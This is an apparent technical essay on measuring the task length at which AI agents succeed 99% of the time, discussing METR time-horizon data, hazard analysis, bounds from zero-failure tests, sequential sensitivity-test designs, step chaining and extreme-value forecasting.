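The bottom two rows are the most worrying because the evidence for rising hazards on Time Horizon 1.1 disappears when tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times are analyzed separately. The smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. The median distance over all AIs that Zhao could include was 0.66 doublings with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times. One possible reason both subsets give a larger distance is that METR estimated the times of most of its longest tasks, so the mix of measured and estimated times changes with task length. Zhao lists this and timing errors as possible explanations but can't tell which is right.

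Classical timing errors alone would probably not create the result, because they make the distance look larger and so hide a rising hazard. Barry's SIMEX correction reduced the median distance for leading AIs from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings on Time Horizon 1.1.

Correlated runs would have the opposite effect. If a server fault makes several runs of a task fail together, their results match more often than the task's difficulty explains, and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, counting a new batch after any gap of an hour or more between start times. On Time Horizon 1.1, an extra correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the AI, would be enough to bring the estimate up to one doubling. He found no sign of extra correlation within batches, but his test would usually miss one as small as 0.1, and it can't detect problems that affect all batches.

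METR's procedures could also bias the estimate. METR says runs often need restarting because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If this happens more on hard, long tasks, the set of repeated runs is no longer a fair sample. In one of Zhao's artificial examples, this kind of selection increased the distance from 1 doubling to 1.14, and in another to 1.73.

The model also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian's model lets the spread change with length, and their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which conflicts with the log-logistic curve that Zhao assumes. His result for leading AIs mostly held when he dropped all tasks under eight minutes, but the remaining data still include much of the flat stretch.

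Even if the distance is correctly measured and below one doubling, that would not prove that AIs become more likely to fail as they work. That conclusion assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Two-hour tasks may instead be more than twice as hard for AIs from the start. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao proposes testing AIs repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

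His paper is a single-author preprint. He states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The proof that a success curve can't show how hazards change rests on established results in survival analysis, doesn't depend on METR's data, and is much more secure than the claim that hazards rise.

### Using repeated runs near 99%

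Zhao's fits also allow a rough estimate of how often failures would repeat at T99. For Claude Opus 4.6, the distance is 0.53 doublings. If the fitted model still holds at T99, Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance of failing again on a task of that length that it had failed once. This chance ranges from 53% to 87% over the interval for the distance, with the slope held fixed. Opus 4.6 would then be closer to the consistent AI than to the erratic one, and one retry would fix only about a quarter of its failures. But this estimate extends the curve to lengths where METR has few tasks, so an evaluator should measure repeat failures directly.

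That measurement takes few extra runs. If an AI fails three of 300 tasks, running each of the three ten more times takes 30 runs, whereas repeating the whole suite ten times takes 3,000. An AI that fails the same tasks every time would fail all 30, while an erratic AI with a 1% failure rate on every task would most likely fail none. The evaluator must still count the original three failures in the score. Counting a task as solved when a later run succeeds would measure success with retries, and would raise the erratic AI's score from 99% to almost 100%.

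Reruns also help to find broken tasks. If several strong AIs fail a task in every run but solve others like it, the task is worth checking. Many benchmarks need such checks. *ShellBench* (2026) compares its own set of 100 everyday tasks for AIs with 26 other benchmarks and finds that only seven of them report having at least two people check every task. Reruns alone don't show whether a task is broken or just too hard, so someone still has to read it. They can also miss intermittent faults. If a test sometimes times out on a slow server, a reliable AI will look erratic. Scoring the same finished attempt several times would reveal that problem.

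Someone who wants to use an AI for one recurring job can measure its reliability on that job with repeated runs alone. Showing a 99% success rate on a single task takes 299 runs without a failure, but nobody has to write new tasks or time more people. Repeated runs also make it easier to compare two versions of an AI. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that one version solves in every run and the other fails at least once. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't distort the comparison.

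Repeated runs cannot replace new tasks when the claim is about all work of a given length. Even if an evaluator knew from endless reruns that an AI always solves the same 50 tasks, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on all work of that length is at least 94.2%. An evaluator estimating T99 should therefore run most tasks once and rerun only those the AI fails.

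## Tests designed for the upper end of the curve

METR built its suite mainly to measure T50, but an evaluator who can write new tasks could build one that bounds T99 directly. The simplest design requires several hundred short tasks and only one assumption, that success rates never rise as tasks get longer. Designs with fewer tasks require further assumptions about how AIs fail.

### A bound that needs no curve

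Suppose an evaluator independently draws 299 tasks that each take people more than two minutes, and an AI solves them all. If the AI's success rate at two minutes were below 99%, its chance of success on each of these longer tasks would also be below 99%, and its chance of solving all 299 would be less than 0.99^299, or about 5%. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that T99 is at least two minutes.

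The evaluator can mix task lengths in any proportion if every task takes longer than two minutes. The test can also allow failures if it includes more tasks, such as one failure in 473 tasks.

Shorter tasks give an upper bound by the same reasoning. If an AI fails seven of 299 tasks that all take less than ten minutes, its success rate on them is below 99% with 95% confidence. Its success rate at ten minutes can't be higher, so T99 is at most ten minutes. If the AI fails more often, fewer tasks can be enough, such as 35 tasks with two failures. But two broken tasks would give the same result, so the evaluator has to check every failure that the bound depends on.

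If each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that both are right could be as low as 90%. To get 95% for the pair, the evaluator can use 97.5% for each, which raises the zero-failure test to 368 tasks.

Tasks much longer than the cut-off make the lower bound harder to establish. Suppose an AI has a constant hazard and a true T99 of 20 minutes. It has a 74% chance of solving all 299 tasks if each takes just over two minutes, but only a 31% chance if their lengths are spread evenly between two and 20 minutes on a logarithmic scale.

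The bound will usually be well below the true T99. An AI needs a success rate of about 99.8% to have an even chance of passing the 299-task test. With a constant hazard, it reaches that rate on tasks about a quarter as long as its T99. With a log-logistic slope of 0.6, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, it reaches that rate on tasks about a twelfth as long as its T99.

The method makes three assumptions about the tasks:

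- **Success falls with length.** This could fail if tasks of different lengths come from different sources. If the two-minute tasks are mostly visual puzzles and the three-minute tasks are mostly file conversions, an AI may do better on the longer ones.
- **The tasks are a random sample.** At each length, the evaluator has to draw independently from the population of tasks that the claim is about. Repeated runs and near-identical tasks don't count as separate draws.
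- **The tasks really take longer than the cut-off.** If 30 of the 299 tasks actually take less than two minutes, the other 269 support a success rate of only 98.9%.

A safety margin helps with the last assumption. Barry estimates that about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, so only about a tenth of tasks timed once at six minutes would have a true length under two minutes.

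The evaluator needs evidence that each task is long enough, but doesn't need exact times. Even a failed human attempt can help. Kwa points out in his note for METR that if someone works for X hours without finishing, that is evidence the task takes more than X hours. METR excludes such attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so an evaluator who uses them should check why each person failed.

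Timing people on short tasks takes relatively few hours. Three attempts at each of 299 three-minute tasks take about 45 hours, compared with the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's first suite. For 90-minute tasks, the total is about 1,350 hours. For tasks of about two minutes, most of the work is probably in writing 299 different tasks and checking that their scoring works.

### Where to place the tasks

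Results near T50 can be used to estimate T99 only by assuming the shape of the curve, so an evaluator has to either rely on that assumption or test near T99.

Engineers face a similar choice when they test detonators. They may want to know the current at which 99.9% of a production lot will fire, but they can test each detonator only once, because even a current too weak to fire it can alter it. So they have developed methods for choosing each test current based on the results of earlier tests.

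If the shape of the curve is known, the best settings to test may be far from the target. For a normal (probit) curve and targets beyond about 94%, Neyer's *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs* finds that the most informative tests are at the two settings where success rates are about 94% and 6%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probit curve matched to its T50 and T80 puts those points at task lengths of about nine minutes and 940 hours. Building a set of 940-hour tasks is impractical, and it would improve the T99 estimate only if a single probit curve described success rates at both lengths.

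The alternative is to move towards the target during the test. In 1951, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a simple rule for this. Applied to task lengths, with a target success rate q, it is

ln t_(n+1) = ln t_n + a_n(y_n − q)

Here t_n is the length of the nth task, y_n is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a_n is a step size that shrinks as the test goes on. Each success makes the next task longer and each failure makes it shorter. At q = 0.99, a failure changes the length 99 times as much as a success does, so it takes many successes to offset one unlucky failure.

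Joseph (2004), in *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data*, replaces the fixed target q with a moving target q_n that starts closer to 50%:

q_n = Φ(z_q/√(1 + ν_n)), where ν_n = b²τ_n²

As before, b is the slope of a probit curve. The term τ_n is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about ln T_q. As that uncertainty shrinks, q_n approaches q. For example, if q is 99% and ν_n starts at 1, the first target is 95%, so a failure moves the length only 19 times as far as a success.

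The procedure also sets the step sizes, using the normal density φ:

a_n = ν_n φ(z_q/√(1 + ν_n)) / [b√(1 + ν_n) q_n(1 − q_n)]

After each test, the procedure subtracts b²a_n²q_n(1 − q_n) from ν_n. The evaluator can calculate the whole sequence of targets and steps in advance but has to guess the slope b. If the guess is wrong, the procedure still eventually reaches the target, but it can take much longer.

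In one example with a 25% target, the test starts at exactly the right setting, but the first result is unlucky. The original rule then needs at least 30 more steps to return to the target, while Joseph's needs five. Joseph also simulated 20-test experiments with six curves, 1,000 times each, for targets from 10% to 90%. The new rule had smaller errors than the original at extreme targets and about the same errors near 50%.

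Those simulations only cover targets well below 99%. Wang, Tian and Wu (2015), in *A Skewed Version of the Robbins-Monro-Joseph Procedure for Binary Response*, report that Joseph's rule performs poorly at targets of 1% or less and 99% or more. Their version, which penalises overshooting and undershooting differently, did clearly better in simulations at such targets.

### The three-phase design and its accuracy

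Joseph's rule works best when it starts near the target. In 2014, Jeff Wu and Yubin Tian proposed a design called *3pod* that first finds a good starting point. Wu, in *A new procedure for sensitivity testing with two stress factors*, summarises its phases as search, estimate and approximate:

1. **Search.** The tester tries widely spaced settings until the results overlap, with a failure at some setting that is easier than one that succeeded. Without an overlap, the data can't determine a slope.
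2. **Estimate.** The next settings are those that most reduce the joint uncertainty about the middle and the spread of a fitted curve.
3. **Approximate.** The tester calculates the target from the fitted curve, starts there, and continues with Joseph's rule.

Roediger (2020) gives a simulated example in *Gonogo* with a 90% target, using the skewed rule in the third and last phase. The three phases take 10, 6 and 15 tests. In the third, one failure moves the setting by 1.10 units, and nine successes in a row move it back by only 0.95.

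Neyer compared 3pod and Joseph's rule with his own design, which assumes a normal curve throughout. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated setting, in standard deviations of the true curve. Each range covers initial guesses of that standard deviation from half to four times its true value. By symmetry, a 1% target is as difficult as a 99% target.

| Target | Tests | Joseph's rule | 3pod | Neyer's design |
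|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| 1% | 60 | 0.41 to 4.95 | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 0.60 to 8.44 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.53 |

Joseph's rule is accurate with a good initial guess but can be useless with a bad one. The first two phases of 3pod protect against bad guesses. Neyer's design has the smallest errors at the two most extreme targets unless the initial guess is good, but it had an advantage because the simulation used the normal curve that the design assumes. Neyer sells software that competes with 3pod, and copied the results for 3pod and Joseph's rule from Wu and Tian's paper.

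These errors are large when converted to task lengths. Opus 4.6's probit curve has a standard deviation of about 2.8 in the natural logarithm of human time. An error of half a standard deviation therefore changes the T99 estimate by a factor of about four, even if the curve is right and the 60 tests are independent.

More tests near the target would help, but each one provides little information. Under a probit curve with a known slope, a test at the 99% point provides about one-ninth as much information about T99 as a test at the midpoint provides about T50. Even with 300 independent tests near Opus 4.6's T99, the 95% range would run from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

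Tests too close to the midpoint can also bias the estimate. Johnson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*, simulated seven designs for testing armour with 20 or 40 shots to estimate the velocity at which 10% of projectiles get through. Five of the seven tended to give estimates too close to the 50% velocity because they put more shots there, even though the analysis used the correct type of curve. Joseph's rule had the least bias at 10% but was among the worst at 50%, while 3pod was the most robust across both.

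Teller, Steinberg and colleagues (2016) describe the same trade-off in *New Methods for Sensitivity Tests of Explosive Devices*. Methods such as Joseph's can find a target without the right curve, but they give little information about other success rates. Teller and colleagues also note that real tests of explosives are often too small for such methods. Neyer estimates that it takes about 10,000 tests to measure a 0.1% probability to within 50%, with 90% confidence and no assumed curve. By the same calculation, a 1% failure rate takes about 1,000 tests.

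### When the setting is a task

An evaluator can't set task difficulty as exactly as an engineer can set the current for each new detonator from a lot, because two ten-minute tasks may require entirely different skills. Each step of a sequential test would need a new task, drawn at random from all tasks of the chosen length, so the evaluator would need a stock of tasks at every length the test might reach.

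Sequential designs save detonators, but in an AI evaluation they would mainly save runs, which usually cost much less than writing tasks and timing people, so the benefit would be much smaller. The saving would be larger if the evaluator wrote each task only when the test required it. But evaluators can't write a task to take exactly three minutes, and they learn how long a task takes only after people have tried it.

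Errors in human times also matter more than errors in velocity do in armour tests. Johnson and colleagues let each simulated shot miss its intended velocity by up to 10 feet per second. The standard deviation of this error was at most 8% of the curve's standard deviation, but one design still became erratic in longer tests because its steps became smaller than the error. When a human time comes from a single timed attempt, the error Barry gives is about 28% of the standard deviation of Opus 4.6's curve.

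A coarser sequential design suits tasks better. The evaluator prepares a separate set of 299 tasks for each doubling of length and tests the AI on the set with the shortest tasks first. The AI moves on to the next set only if it solves every task, so the test stops at the first set with a failure. The lower end of the length range for the last set it passed is a lower bound on T99.

The bound keeps its 95% confidence however many sets the AI passes. It is false only if the AI passes the first set that lies entirely above its true T99, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Starting with the longest set and working down would give the AI several chances to pass a set above its T99, so each test would have to be stricter. Four sets, with task lengths starting at 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes and four minutes, need 1,196 tasks in total. They can support a claim that T99 is at least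 four minutes, and the evaluator can reuse them for other AIs.

### Chaining simple steps

An evaluator can make rare failures visible by requiring many correct steps in a row. If every step has the same success rate p, failures are independent, and the AI never corrects a mistake, a chain of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which the success rate is s:

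H = ln s/ln p

At a step success rate of 99%, half of all 69-step chains fail. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps for half to fail, so a difference that is hard to see in single steps becomes a tenfold difference in chain length.

The evaluator can also estimate an AI's step success rate from how many chains it completes. If an AI completes 25 of 50 chains with 69 steps each, the 95% interval for its step success rate is 98.5% to 99.4%. The evaluator has to score only 50 final answers, although the AI has to attempt up to 3,450 steps.

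Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that a model's success rate is the same at every step. They gave language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its chains by turn 15. If its success rate had been the same at every step, that rate would have been about 95.5%, well below its first-step result.

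The models became less accurate as the chain went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a set in which they controlled the error rate. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it was lower still when more of them were wrong. Errors in the earlier answers did not lead models that reason before answering to make more mistakes.

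Those models also managed much longer chains. When given many words at once, GPT-5 could handle more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If half of the chains succeed at these lengths and the success rate per step is constant, GPT-5 would fail about once in 3,000 steps and Claude about once in 620. Measuring such rates one step at a time would require scoring thousands of steps.

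The result applies only to steps like these. Adding numbers correctly 3,000 times provides little information about how often GPT-5 fails at ten-minute programming tasks.

An evaluator could instead chain different tasks from the relevant population, but 30 chains of ten two-minute tasks still require 300 tasks. If each task can be scored on its own, chaining them adds no information about single tasks and creates the risk that one mistake causes the next. Chains are mainly useful for repetitive work whose steps a computer can generate.

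### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Another approach considers the small chance that an AI can have of failing a task it has solved in every attempt so far. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict rare harmful outputs, which may not appear when a developer tests a model on a thousand requests before release but may appear once users send billions.

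For each request, Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that the model produces the harmful output. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + c

for large ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger sets of requests.

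For example, suppose one request in 100 has a harmful-output probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The base-ten logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from −4 to −3. On the fitted line, its magnitude shrinks by a quarter again with each further factor of ten, so one request in 100,000 should have a probability of at least 2%.

Jones and colleagues applied an extreme-value method to 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. When 900 requests were used to forecast misuse among 90,000, the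 extreme-value method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

In principle, the same method could describe how failure probabilities vary among tasks of the same length. The evaluator would estimate a failure probability for each task, extend the line to rarer and harder tasks, and average over all the tasks to get a success rate. Nobody appears to have tried this for time horizons, and there are three obstacles.

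Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific output directly from the model, without generating repeated answers. A software task has many possible solutions and many steps, so an evaluator would have to run it repeatedly to estimate how often the model fails. If the model fails 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For 200 such tasks, that is about 60,000 runs, compared with about 1,000 in a full METR evaluation, according to METR.

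The pattern may also not exist. If an AI always fails some tasks and never fails the others, there are no intermediate probabilities to extrapolate from. On many tasks, METR's repeated runs all had the same outcome, which suggests that this is at least partly the case.

Finally, the forecasts are too imprecise for a 99% threshold. If a forecast failure rate of 0.5% is off by up to a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The method could still help an evaluator decide which kinds of task to investigate further.

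### How to report the results

A one-sided bound is often the most informative result an evaluator can give about T99. For example, the claim "T99 is at least two minutes, with 95% confidence, based on 299 tasks and no failures" is easier to check than a point estimate of six minutes from a fitted curve. The evaluator should also report how they chose the tasks, and confirm that they fixed the cut-off and the number of allowed failures before testing.

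When several hundred tasks are too expensive, T90 or T95 is a more realistic goal. The zero-failure test takes 29 tasks for T90 and 59 for T95. With 124 tasks, the evaluator can allow two failures at the 95% standard, and an AI with a true success rate of 99% has an 87% chance of passing.

Time horizons at lower success rates also depend less on the choice of curve. The table extends the earlier comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, in which every curve has the same T50 and T80.

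| Curve | T90 | T95 | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 21 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 69 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 18 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 15 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Cauchy | 3.9 minutes | 1 second | practically zero |

Without the Cauchy curve, the highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 1.4 at T90, 2.2 at T95 and about 10 at T99. Evaluators who publish a fitted horizon above T80 should report it under several curves, with the interval for each.

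METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so Moss, Zhao, and Nguyen and Fithian could test other models on the same data. For T99, the most useful additions would be each run's original and corrected scores, the reason for each correction, and the number and spread of the human times behind each task. Other researchers could then recalculate a bound after removing a doubtful task or reversing a disputed correction. An evaluator can publish all of this for private tasks without releasing the tasks themselves.
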